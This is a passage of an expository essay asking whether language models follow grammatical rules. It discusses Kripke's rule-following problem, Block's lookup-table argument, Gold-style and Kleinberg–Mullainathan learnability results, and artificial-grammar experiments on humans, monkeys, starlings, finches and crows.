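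Strings have the same problem. If someone has written a^n b^n only up to n = 10, the strings fit both the rule "write as many b's as a's" and the rule "write as many b's as a's up to ten, and after that always write five b's". Indefinitely many other rules also fit, because the change can come anywhere after the longest string so far, and any instruction can follow it.

Kripke's sceptic asks which fact about you made it true that you meant plus. Even someone who knew everything about your past behaviour and your state of mind would have to answer that question. It resembles the familiar problem of predicting new cases from a finite number of old ones, but the sceptic isn't asking for a prediction.

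An obvious proposal is that meaning plus consists in being disposed to give the sum, as you were disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* groups Kripke's objections to this account under finitude, systematic error and normativity. Your dispositions are finite because some numbers are too long for you to take in, so they fit plus no better than they fit a version of quus that differs from it only for those numbers. People also make systematic mistakes. If you are disposed to forget to carry, the dispositional account seems to imply that you mean some other function and are computing it correctly. Finally, meaning plus is supposed to determine what you *should* answer, but a disposition determines only what you will answer.

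Defenders of dispositions can say that you would give the right sum if you had enough memory and time. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do, and that we can't simply stipulate that they would still add correctly. This is a good reply if we know only your answers, but it is weaker if we also know how you get them. If you add column by column and carry, you handle the hundredth column in the same way as the second, and we can work out what the procedure would give with more paper. Cain (2005) gives a related answer to Quine, Kripke and Wright in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, with an account of rules that emphasises the causes of our linguistic abilities. These causes don't obviously explain normativity, though, because we can't tell which of a mechanism's outputs are mistakes just from a description of how it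 works.

The problem affects machines as much as people. Kripke pointed out that a real calculating machine has finitely many parts and can break down, so its physical behaviour doesn't determine which function it is supposed to compute. Someone who uses his argument to deny that a language model follows Python's rules also has to deny that human programmers follow them, or find a relevant difference between the two.

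The problem of normativity is milder for Python, because programmers have a public standard and can call a string invalid without knowing what its writer meant. But even the standard has a finitude problem, because the usual Python parser stops with an error when more than 200 brackets are open at once, while the written grammar has no such limit. Whether a text with 201 nested brackets counts as Python therefore depends on whether we go by the parser or the written grammar.

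### The lookup table

To judge how much valid code should count as evidence, we need some idea of what a system without the grammar could do. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an extreme example. Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After your next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on. Its replies are sensible whatever you type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

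Block was arguing against views like Michael Dummett's. Dummett wrote that if a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, we would be as justified in crediting it with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning as we would a human, even if its internal mechanism was entirely different. Block agrees that different mechanisms can be equally good. He imagines Martians who talk, publish and make films as we do but process information quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some mechanisms, such as the lookup table, are not good enough. Similarly, a network might know a grammar that differs from the official one, but a list of memorised strings isn't a grammar of any interesting kind.

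The model that handles a^n b^n only up to n = 10 could be a table of this kind. It would store ten strings and print each one about as often as the fair-coin source does. (Their probabilities add up to 1023/1024, so we scale them up slightly.) The table leaves out only the longer strings, whose total probability is 2^-10. The chance that 1,000 strings from the true source include none of these is

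```
(1 - 2^-10)^1000 ≈ 0.38
```

About 38% of 1,000-string samples from a generator that follows the rule contain only strings the table could also produce. Every sample from the table does, so seeing such a sample multiplies the odds in favour of the table by about 2.7 (1/0.38). A single string longer than any the table can produce rules the table out.

A tester needs about 3,070 strings from the source to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one longer string. If the table stores another ten strings, the tester needs over three million. In both cases, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from source to table is infinite because the table gives zero probability to strings that the source can produce. Yet a sample of ordinary size may contain none of those strings.

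The test is much better if the tester chooses the strings to be continued. The ten-string table has nothing to print when it is given eleven a's and asked to continue. Block's machine needed so many entries because it had to reply to whatever the interrogator typed. A model that generates strings freely never has to continue a string the tester chose, so free generation is an especially easy test for a table to pass.

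The usual objection is that such tables are impossibly large for any rich language. Block considers it, starting from an estimate that English has 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour-long conversation contains about 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence.

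That answer is reasonable for Block's purpose, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that an actual network is a lookup table. Even the subtraction language has 10^20 strings with exactly twenty digits. Storing them all, at one byte per symbol, would take about 14 billion times as much memory as the largest model Austin and colleagues tested (at two bytes per parameter). If a network of that size could handle randomly chosen strings of this length, it would have to be doing something other than looking them up.

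The size argument shows that the network must use some regularity in the language, but it doesn't show that the regularity is the grammar. The model that predicts each symbol from only the previous one is tiny and can produce infinitely many a^n b^n strings, but two-thirds of its output is invalid. A more serious alternative is a hybrid that Block mentions, which stores a modest number of conversations and uses simple tricks for the rest. The size argument doesn't rule out a similar hybrid for code, such as a network that stores common templates and fills in new variable names.

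The size argument also doesn't save the view that only output matters. Block considers someone who amends the definition of intelligence to require sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. He points out that this person has conceded his argument by adding a condition on what happens inside the machine.

Evans's kind of evidence can help distinguish a table from a grammar. Suppose we train both the ten-string table and a network that has the rule S → aSb on the new strings c, acb and aacbb. The table gains three entries. If the network learns that c can stand wherever S can, it should also start to generate aaacbbb and longer strings of the same kind, because it already has a component that puts an a and a b around S. Damaging that component should stop the network from nesting at any depth, while damaging the table could remove the entry for n = 6 and leave n = 7 intact.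 Experimenters can make such changes to a network deliberately.

Results like these wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who can invent a quus-like rule to fit any finite pattern of learning and damage. A distributed network might also give mixed results, with a change spreading to some related strings but not others. But two systems that produce exactly the same strings can differ in their patterns of learning and damage, so these patterns can distinguish systems that more samples of ordinary output can't.

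## What can be inferred from strings in principle

A learner who has seen a^n b^n only up to n = 10 may need more examples. But mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that some languages cannot be learned even from an endless supply of examples.

### Identification in the limit

Gold (1967), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, described learning as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language from a list that both players know, then shows the learner its strings one at a time. The adversary may choose any order and repeat strings, but must eventually show every string in the language. After each string, the learner names a language from the list. The learner gets no feedback on its guesses and never sees strings outside the language. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some step on, even if it can't tell when it has reached that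 step.

Gold proved that no learner can do this if the list contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Suppose the infinite one is a^n b^n. Let F1 contain only ab, F2 contain ab and aabb, and so on, so that F10 is the language of the ten-string table. The adversary begins by showing ab over and over. The learner has to guess F1 eventually, or it would fail when F1 is the target. Once it does, the adversary adds aabb and keeps repeating the two strings until the learner guesses F2. Then the adversary adds aaabbb, and so on.

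If the learner never guesses the finite language at some stage, it fails on that language. If it guesses each one in turn, the adversary shows every string of a^n b^n, and the learner guesses wrong infinitely often. The same method works for any infinite language, because its first n strings form a finite language that is on the list.

Valid examples can refute a guess that is too small, but not one that is too large. A learner who wrongly guesses F10 will find out when a longer string appears, but one who guesses a^n b^n when the target is F10 will never find out. Gold's theorem applies to both the regular and the context-free languages, because each class includes all the finite languages and many infinite ones.

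The problem disappears if the learner also sees invalid strings, labelled as invalid. It can then always guess the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language ahead of the target eventually conflicts with a label, so the guesses settle on the target. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, credit Gold with showing that this works for any countable list, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Python's parser supplies a negative example every time it rejects a program, so Gold's theorem doesn't apply to a learner that can run the parser.

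### Tell-tale sets

Angluin (1980), in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data*, worked out exactly which lists allow identification. Her condition uses what later authors call a tell-tale. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set of strings from L that no smaller language on the list contains, where "smaller" means a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen L's tell-tale, it can guess L without the risk that the target is a smaller language inside L. Identification is possible exactly when every language on the list has a tell-tale. (If the learner has to be a computer program, some procedure must also be able to list the tell-tales.)

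Here is an infinite list of languages that shows how the condition can fail:

```
Any   one or more a's, then one or more b's, in any numbers
D0    the same, but with equal numbers of a's and b's
D1    the same, but with numbers that differ by at most 1
D2    the same, but with numbers that differ by at most 2
...
```

D0 is a^n b^n. The single string aaab is a tell-tale for D2, because it has two more a's than b's, which rules out D0 and D1. But Any has no tell-tale, because every finite set of its strings has some largest difference k between the number of a's and the number of b's, and the smaller language Dk contains the whole set. Therefore, no learner can identify every language on this list.

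Whether a learner can identify a language depends on the other candidates, not on how complicated the language is. If we remove Any from the list, identification becomes easy, because the learner can guess Dk for the largest difference k seen so far. Yet Any is the simplest language on the list and the only one that a finite automaton can recognise.

### Generating without identifying

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) changes the learner's task in Gold's game from naming the language to producing strings, which is what a language model has to do. After each example the learner outputs a string, and it succeeds if, from some step on, every output is a valid string that the adversary hasn't yet shown. The paper proves that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, including the list of all infinite context-free languages. The languages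 must be infinite because the learner would run out of new strings in a finite one.

The learner can check whether a string belongs to a given language on the list, but not whether it belongs to the target. It can fail if it generates from each language in order, moving to the next only when an example refutes the current one. With the list above, if the target is D0, no example ever refutes Any, so the learner could keep generating invalid strings such as aab forever.

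In their solution, Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language *consistent* if it contains all the examples so far, and *critical* if it is also a subset of every consistent language before it on the list. At step t, the learner considers only the first t languages. It picks the last critical one and outputs the first string in that language that the adversary hasn't shown. In the run below, shorter strings come first, and strings of equal length are in alphabetical order.

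| Step | New example | Consistent | Critical | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab | Any | Any | aab |
| 2 | aabb | Any, D0 | Any, D0 | aaabbb |
| 3 | aab | Any, D1 | Any, D1 | abb |
| 4 | abb | Any, D1, D2 | Any, D1 | aaabb |
| 5 | aaab | Any, D2, D3 | Any, D2 | abbb |

At step 3 the example aab refutes D0. At step 4 D2 is consistent, but it isn't a subset of D1, so the learner stays with D1. At step 5 aaab refutes D1, and the learner moves to D2. (This version assumes that the learner can tell whether one language is a subset of another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give a version that only checks individual strings, by comparing larger and larger finite portions of the languages.)

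The outputs eventually stay valid because only finitely many languages come before the target on the list. Any of these that doesn't contain the whole target lacks at least one of the target's strings, and is refuted when the adversary shows that string, as it eventually must. After some step, all the earlier languages that remain consistent contain the target, so the target is critical from then on. By definition, any critical language further down the list is a subset of the target. Once the learner has also got far enough down the list to consider the target, it therefore generates from the target or a subset of it.

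If the adversary in this run chose D2, the learner has found the right language at step 5 and will stay with it. But the adversary could have shown the same five strings if the target was Any. The learner will then change its guess whenever it sees a larger difference, perhaps to D7 and later to D40, and will never settle on one language. Its outputs will still be valid, because all these languages are subsets of Any. If the target had been D0, the first output, aab, would have been the only mistake.

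On this particular list, a learner could do just as well by always writing a string of the form a^n b^n that is longer than every example so far, because such strings belong to every language on the list. Other lists have no strings that belong to every language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example where each language is an infinite sequence of whole numbers with equal steps, such as 5, 12, 19 and so on, plus any finite set of extra whole numbers. No unseen number is certain to belong to the target, because all the examples so far could be extras. But the learner can take the two largest numbers so far, say 40 and 47, and output 54. Eventually the two largest numbers will always come from the sequence, and the output will always be valid, although the learner can't tell when this has happened.

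In this model, for the list that starts with Any, one learner eventually writes only valid new strings whatever the target is, but no learner can identify the target in every case. So even checking forever that a model's strings are valid and new would not establish a set match.

This does not support the view that networks mimic languages without rules. The learner in the proof can test whether a string belongs to any candidate language, and once it has a consistent candidate, it always generates from a definite language on the list. It therefore uses rules, though possibly those of the wrong language. The theorem shows that a learner can produce valid output without having the right language, but it does not establish whether a system without any grammar could do as well.

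### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that a successful learner exists, but the learner in the proof searches a numbered list of languages. Neural networks are not trained this way, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would lead to the same behaviour. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes the formal model as separating the informational side of generation from statistical assumptions and implementation details. The model deals only with sets of strings, so a successful learner can still assign the wrong probabilities to those strings.

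There is also no general limit on how many examples the learner needs. In the original algorithm, the number can depend on the order in which the adversary shows the strings. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found a learner for which the number depends only on the list and the target. This learner goes down the list and keeps track of the strings that the consistent languages share, skipping any language that would leave only finitely many. This requires determining whether an intersection is infinite. They proved that no learner limited to membership tests can offer the same guarantee for all lists, even if each list has only two languages.

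For a finite list of candidate languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a bound on the number of strings needed to generate correctly, whichever language is the target. Identification has no such bound, even with two candidates. If these are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", the adversary can show a million even-length strings and either language could still be the target.

The list must be countable, or the theorem can fail. If the candidates are all the infinite sets of strings, the list is uncountable, and the adversary can avoid ever showing a string that the learner has output. The target can then be the set of strings the adversary did show, which makes the learner wrong at every step. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) works out which families of languages, countable or not, allow generation. The countability requirement doesn't matter for languages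 with written grammars, because the possible grammars are countable.

Prompts can expose a lookup table, but a learner can eventually answer all prompts of certain kinds correctly without having identified the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan let the adversary supply a prompt at each step, and proved that generation in the limit is still possible if every language on the list has arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. The prompt aaa meets this condition for the list above, but aab doesn't, because its only continuation in D0 is aabb. For context-free languages, they needed each prompt to have only one new valid continuation in the target language.

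The learner also remembers every example, which is a generous assumption. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies learners with less memory. According to *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of formalised results in this field, that work includes a list of three languages on which a learner fails if it remembers only the last language it proposed. The library's developers used the same three languages to show that a deterministic learner that must propose languages from the list can fail even with unlimited memory if the adversary can mix the learner's own earlier outputs into the examples.

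### Covering the language

Generation in the limit doesn't require variety. If the target is Any, the learner at step 5 writes only strings whose numbers of a's and b's differ by at most two, so it omits infinitely many valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss of *breadth* is unavoidable.

The answer depends on how much of the language the output must cover. The strictest requirement is exact breadth, where the strings that the learner could output are exactly the target's unseen strings. Together with the examples, these make up the whole target, so this is a set match. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that exact breadth is impossible on any list that doesn't allow identification. That proof covered a broad class of generators, including any that write one token at a time. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations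 for Language Generation*, later extended it to all generators and worked out what weaker requirements need:

| What the learner must eventually be able to output | Which countable lists allow it |
|---|---|
| Infinitely many valid strings and no invalid ones | All |
| All but finitely many valid strings and no invalid ones (approximate breadth) | Those that meet a weaker tell-tale condition |
| Every valid string and at most finitely many invalid ones | Those that meet the same weaker condition |
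| Every valid string and no invalid ones (exact breadth) | Those that allow identification |
| A set closer to the target than to any other language on the list | Those that allow identification |

In the last row, "closer" means that fewer strings belong to only one of the two sets. The weaker condition allows a smaller language to contain L's tell-tale as long as that language lacks only finitely many of L's strings. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found that this condition also determines whether what they call exhaustive generation is possible. In this kind of generation, the learner's examples and past outputs count towards covering the language, and the learner can make finitely many further mistakes.

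One of their examples shows the difference between the two conditions. Put in terms of a^n b^n, the list contains the full language and, for each k, a version that lacks only the string a^k b^k. No learner can identify every language on this list, because any finite set of examples leaves infinitely many strings that might be the missing one. But a learner that can output every a^n b^n with n greater than t at step t achieves approximate breadth. Once t reaches k, all these strings are valid, and the learner leaves out only finitely many strings of the language. It does this without determining which string, if any, is missing.

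This learner keeps changing the set of strings it could output. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if the set must eventually stop changing, approximate breadth is again as hard as identification. On the list that begins with Any, even approximate breadth is impossible, because each Dk lacks infinitely many of the strings in Any.

A learner can still cover a good share of the language. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed a measure of this in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). It uses the fraction of the target's first N strings, listed in a fixed order, that the learner ever outputs. The lower density is, roughly, the lowest level to which this fraction keeps returning as N grows. The perfect squares have density zero among the whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of them. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) notes that the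 original algorithm's output can be this sparse.

Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8 on every countable list. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) reports that they later raised this to 1/2, the best possible guarantee for a deterministic learner. One half is a natural limit because the adversary can also use up a new string at every step. A lower density of 1/2 still allows increasingly long gaps in coverage if they are rare. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) addresses such gaps with a stricter measure, lower Banach density.

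So a model can also produce valid and fairly varied output without identifying the language. Exact breadth, which means generating every string in the language and no others, does require identification, but no finite sample of a model's output can show that the model has exact breadth. Even identifying the language doesn't determine which of several weakly equivalent grammars the source used.

### Random samples

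Real text doesn't come from an adversary, so we can instead treat each example as an independent random draw from a distribution whose support is the target language. This assumption alone doesn't help with identification. *On the Limits of Language Generation*, by Kalavasis and colleagues, describes a 1988 result by Angluin that if a list doesn't allow identification in Gold's game, then for any learner, some distribution gives it at least a one-in-three chance of never settling on the target. In generation, by contrast, a learner's probability of error can fall exponentially with the number of examples on every countable list, but how soon the fall begins depends on the unknown distribution.

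Randomness helps much more if the learner knows something about the probabilities. That is why the absence of strings with more than ten a's could count as evidence for the ten-string table over the fair-coin grammar. But if the source can have any distribution, it might produce such strings only once in a trillion, and their absence from 10,000 examples would be almost no evidence.

In his thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, Horning (1969) showed that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free grammars from random samples by weighing each grammar's prior probability against how well it predicts the examples. The examples must be drawn independently from a grammar on the learner's list. The list must include that grammar's rule probabilities, and the learner must give the grammar a prior above zero. Angluin (1988) also proved a positive result, which extends well beyond context-free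 grammars. It requires a list of distributions that includes the true one, and a single program must be able to approximate the probabilities for every distribution on the list.

Such a learner uses the data only to match a distribution. If two grammars define the same distribution, as the subtraction grammars can, the learner can favour one only because of its prior.

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal Learning' of Natural Language*, assumed only that some computable random process produces the text. They did not require independent strings or a list of grammars. Their learner considers every such process and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If the text is in binary digits and the shortest program for its source is K bits long, the expected squared errors in the learner's predictions add up to at most about 0.35 × K, however long the text is. For a source with K = 1,000,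 at most about 35,000 digits can have an expected squared error of 0.01 or more.

That is a strong guarantee, but no computer can run this learner exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. The result still shows that Gold's theorem doesn't make learning from positive examples hopeless in general. How far the result applies to a network depends on how closely training approximates such a learner, which the result doesn't cover.

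### Prompts that never occur

Chater and Vitányi's bound covers only predictions along text that the source produces, so it doesn't constrain what a learner predicts after a beginning that the source never produces. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) argues that this matters for language models. Training reduces a loss, which averages how improbable the model finds the source's strings, and a prompt with probability zero under the source has no weight in that average.

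Two models can both match the fair-coin source for a^n b^n exactly and still respond differently to a prompt that breaks the grammar. Both have an average loss of 2 bits per string, the lowest possible, and neither ever begins a string with b. If a tester supplies b as a prompt, the first model might add an a and stop, so that the numbers are equal, while the second might add another b and stop. Neither the loss nor the strings that the models generate freely would reveal this difference. The grammar doesn't favour either continuation, since no valid string begins with b. But the first model has kept to one regularity (equal numbers of a's and b's) after the prompt broke another (all the a's come first). Experimenters have given trained networks rule-breaking prompts of this kind.

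Prompts that are merely rare pose a similar problem. About one in a billion strings from the fair-coin source has more than thirty a's. If a model gave each of these strings only a thousandth of its correct probability, the model's average loss would rise by about a hundred-millionth of a bit, so training would do very little to correct the error.

The same gap applies to whether a model uses the rules. Suppose a tester gives both models the new rule S → c and the prompt aac. The symbol c never occurs in the source, so one model could continue with bb, as the rules require, while the other stops at once, and both would still match the source's distribution exactly. Since both would have the same loss on the source, the difference would have to come from factors such as the network's architecture, its starting weights or the training procedure.

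## Experiments on people and animals

Since the 1960s, psychologists have looked for strings that a learner with rules would treat differently from a learner without them, first in experiments on people and later on animals. The subjects see examples but not the grammar's rules, so the results are evidence about set match and mechanism match rather than rule use.

### Letter strings

In 1967 Arthur Reber reported an experiment with strings of consonants from a small finite-state grammar. He asked people to memorise some of the strings, without mentioning rules. He then told them that the strings followed rules, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They did better than chance, although they couldn't state the rules. Reber concluded that people unconsciously abstract the structure of the grammar. *Intact Implicit Learning in Schizophrenia* reports that in most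 experiments of this kind people sort about 60% to 80% of the strings correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

One grammar that he and others later used has the letters M, R, T, V and X, and generates strings such as MTTVRX and VXVT. Many of the 25 possible pairs of neighbouring letters never occur in its strings. Someone who has noticed that X never follows M can reject MXVT without knowing anything else about the grammar.

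Lee Brooks proposed instead that people compare a new string with whole strings they remember. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, report qualified support for this, mainly when people have studied a few strings many times. They suspected that letter pairs explained most of the rest. To test this, they gave 59 students twenty grammatical strings to study for ten minutes. Another 30 students studied only the separate pairs from those strings. Everyone then judged the same fifty strings twice.

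The students who had studied whole strings scored about 62%, and those who had studied pairs of letters scored 57%. But some ungrammatical strings began with an illegal first letter, and students who saw only isolated pairs could not have learned which first letters were legal. Without those strings, the whole-string group scored 59% and the pairs group 61%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

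Students who couldn't have learned the grammar did as well on this test as anyone else, so an ordinary score is almost no evidence of having learned it. The argument about Python lacks a baseline of this kind. The experiment doesn't show that the students who saw whole strings relied on pairs too. The researchers also gave the other group a hint before the test by telling them that half the strings contained only pairs from their list.

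A second experiment tested what students learn from whole strings. Some of its ungrammatical strings contained an illegal pair. Others had only legal pairs but with one in the wrong place, such as MVXV, where VX is misplaced because this grammar allows it only at the start of a string. Students rejected strings with an illegal pair about 20 percentage points more often than grammatical strings, but the gap was only 7 points for strings with a misplaced pair. Students who had studied random strings showed no reliable gap in either case, so the 7 points reflect some learning that knowing the legal pairs can't explain. The gap was 14 points when the misplaced pair came first and about 5 when it came later, though Perruchet and Pacteau call this comparison suggestive at best.

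Reber had evidence that people learn more than the letter pairs they see. In 1977 he and Lewis asked people who had studied some strings to solve anagrams. The frequencies of the pairs in their solutions correlated at 0.72 with the frequencies in the whole language, but at only 0.04 with those in the strings they had studied. Perruchet and Pacteau explained this by the way the anagrams were made. Reber and Lewis had scrambled the grammatical strings that people had not studied, so letters that were underrepresented in the study strings were overrepresented in the anagrams. The letters alone were enough to push people towards pairs typical of the whole language.

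### New symbols

After people study strings such as MTTTV, an experimenter can test them on strings in which each letter is consistently replaced with a new one, so that MTTTV becomes KDDDB. This makes knowledge of particular letter pairs useless. People still classify the new strings better than chance, though not as well as strings in the original letters. In 1996 Knowlton and Squire found this even in people with amnesia, who couldn't recall the groups of letters they had studied.

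The result requires some abstraction, but not necessarily a grammar. People can easily see that MTTTV and KDDDB both have three identical letters in the middle. In *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, a reply to Reber and another critic, Perruchet and Pacteau accepted that transfer may reveal genuine abstraction, but argued that it might happen during the test, while people are consciously working on the new strings. In that case, people might start the test with only a few remembered strings from the study phase.

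Babies are less likely to be consciously solving a puzzle. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of artificial speech in which every sentence followed the same pattern, either ABA, like "ga ti ga", or ABB, like "ga ti ti". The test sentences, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", had only new syllables, so the babies couldn't have used transitions between particular syllables to tell the patterns apart. They still paid attention for longer when the pattern was unfamiliar.

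Critics answered that more general statistics could explain the result. The last two syllables are the same in ABB and different in ABA, so a learner that can already tell "same" from "different" only has to track how often each occurs. Seidenberg and Elman trained a network to judge whether successive syllables were the same, and it could then tell the patterns apart. Marcus objected that this training had supplied the rule. His objection is reasonable, because sameness is a relation that applies to any two syllables, including new ones. But recognizing that the last two syllables match requires much less than a grammar with nesting does.

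### Tamarins, starlings and finches

In 2004, Fitch and Hauser tested whether students and cotton-top tamarins, a species of small monkey, could learn a^n b^n. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) describes the experiment. Every a was a syllable in a woman's voice and every b a syllable in a man's. The experiment also tested a regular language, abab, ababab and so on, for comparison. The students mastered both patterns, but the tamarins noticed violations only of the regular one.

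The monkeys' failure is hard to interpret because, as *Lessons learned in animal acoustic cognition through comparisons with humans* points out, they heard another species' sounds and had no explicit training. In 2006 Gentner and colleagues trained starlings on units of starling song, and the birds learned to recognise a^n b^n.

Fitch and Friederici reject commentators' description of both studies as tests of recursion, in which a rule such as S → aSb applies again to its own result. Counting is enough to recognise a^n b^n, and they think people spontaneously count. At most, success shows that the learner has some memory that a finite automaton lacks.

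Even this conclusion requires the right test strings. A bird that has heard only aabb and aaabbb may have memorised two templates, so the tester should also try aaaabbbb. The starlings trained on aabb accepted longer strings. A bird may also have learned only that a's come before b's, which the tester can check using a string with unequal numbers of each, such as aaabb.

An experiment on zebra finches showed why new sounds matter as well. In 2009 Caroline van Heijningen and colleagues trained eight of the birds to tell aabb from abab. The birds could still do this with new sounds of the familiar types, but seven of the eight failed when the types were also new. The eighth must have used a more abstract rule, though further tests suggested that it was simpler than recursion.

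In another finch experiment, van Heijningen and colleagues rewarded responses to ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. The rule they had in mind was that the first and last sounds are the same. They then played longer strings, and the birds did roughly the opposite of what the rule requires:

| New string | First and last the same? | Last three sounds | Birds' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | Yes | BBA (unrewarded in training) | Mostly none |
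| BAAB | Yes | AAB (unrewarded in training) | Mostly none |
| ABAB | No | BAB (rewarded in training) | More often |
| BABA | No | ABA (rewarded in training) | More often |

In *Sequences and animal intelligence*, Lind and Jon-And (2025) explain this with a model in which each sound leaves a memory trace that quickly fades, so the most recent sounds matter most. They cite a meta-analysis of over 100 experiments to support it, and doubt that "grammar" and "rules" are accurate words for what animals learn about sequences. The finches' original training scores would have fitted either explanation, and only their scores on the longer strings distinguished the two.

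People may rely on shortcuts too. In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) cite follow-up studies in which each a was paired with a particular b. People failed to notice when the b's came in the wrong order, as long as the number of b's was right. They were probably counting, or listening for the switch from a's to b's.

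### Animals that produce brackets

Ferrigno and colleagues tested whether subjects match each opening bracket with its closing partner. Subjects learned to touch four brackets, scattered at random on a screen, in the orders { ( ) } and { [ ] }. In the test, ( ) and [ ] appeared together for the first time, and any order earned positive feedback. A subject that closes the most recently opened bracket first will answer ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ]. One that only remembers roughly where each bracket came in the training orders will give crossed answers, such as ( [ ) ], as often as nested ones. One that follows each bracket with its usual neighbour will answer ( ) [ ].

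American adults gave nested answers 93% of the time, and American children aged three to five did so 43% of the time. Adults from the Tsimane', an indigenous group in Bolivia, took the same test with printed cards and gave nested answers 63% of the time. Three monkeys gave nested answers 26% of the time, well above the 8% expected by chance, but gave crossed answers slightly more often.

After training on two more lists, the monkeys gave 49 nested answers and 19 crossed ones in 200 trials. Ferrigno and colleagues take this as evidence that monkeys can learn the nested structure. However, nested answers still made up about a quarter of the total, while crossed answers had become rarer. Two monkeys clearly preferred nesting, while the third mostly answered in the style of [ ].

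In the most demanding test, which used brackets the monkeys had never seen, they gave 135 nested answers and 109 crossed ones. The paper reports a two-tailed P value of 0.05, but these counts give a two-tailed value of about 0.11, and 0.05 is the one-tailed value. One monkey, Beyoncé, accounts for most of the difference, with 34 nested answers out of 50 (two-tailed P of about 0.015). This is some evidence that a monkey can apply the pattern to new symbols, but it depends on one animal.

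In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022) repeated the first test with two crows. In 212 trials, the crows gave 80 nested answers and 38 crossed ones. Their share of nested answers was about the same as the children's, and they reached it without the extra lists the monkeys were given.

Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot replied that simple associations could produce these answers, and Lind and Jon-And explained how. Every closing bracket had a border around it, and bordered symbols never came first in training, so a crow could learn to leave them until later. Suppose it pecks ( and then [. In training, ] always came straight after [, so it pecks ] next. Only ) remains, so it pecks that last and produces ( [ ] ) without any idea of embedding.

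Liao answered in an interview for Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human* that a crow using the borders would give crossed answers as often as nested ones. That is true if the crow uses only the borders, but in Rey and Fagot's explanation it also uses the learned link from [ to ].

The crows' trials with three pairs of brackets provide a stronger answer. Liao and colleagues trained the crows on two lists of six brackets and then mixed the pairs. Some mixtures contained both outer pairs and one middle pair. In training, none of those open brackets had come just before its own partner, so the crows could not use links between neighbours as a guide. Across all the trials in which two pairs had held the same position in training, the crows nested correctly 31% of the time.

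The researchers compare their results with a chance level below 1%, which assumes that a crow pecks six symbols at random. A crow that used the borders to peck all the open brackets first, and then pecked the closing ones at random, would nest correctly 17% of the time. The crows beat that too, at 31%, but this figure includes trials with an inner pair, where the learned link to the neighbour still helps, so it doesn't refute Rey and Fagot.

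Earlier work with baboons makes their explanation more credible. According to *Structured Sequence Learning*, Rey and colleagues taught baboons only separate pairs of symbols, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. When the baboons then saw A1 followed by A2, they most often chose B2 and then B1, producing a nested string even though they had not been trained on any.

This isn't obviously an alternative to having a rule. If an animal's latest memory is always the strongest, and it responds to the strongest memory first, then on short strings it does what a pushdown automaton does with its stack. In Pinker and Prince's terms, the associations might implement the rule. Tests at greater depth would help to show how far the resemblance goes, but the crows had already trained on three pairs before they were tested with three. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, people learned sequences with one to three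 levels of embedding, and about 40% of them correctly handled the first four-level sequence they met. According to the paper, most earlier studies had tested new strings only at the depths used in training.

### Test strings that fragments can't solve

Reber's kind of grammar made the problem harder than it had to be. As *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* notes, the legal fragments capture most of the structure of a finite-state grammar. With a^n b^n, a tester can choose strings whose fragments cancel out:

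```
Valid:     aabb     aaabbb
Invalid:   aaabb    aabbb
```

Each row contains aa three times, ab twice and bb three times. The rows also match in fragments of three, four and five letters. Suppose a learner scores every fragment, adds up the scores in each string, and accepts any string whose total is above a threshold. Both rows have the same combined total, so the learner can't accept both valid strings and reject both invalid ones.

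A learner that counts would get all four right. Brackets can defeat the counter as well:

```
Valid:     ([{}])   [({})]
Invalid:   ([{})]   [({}])
```

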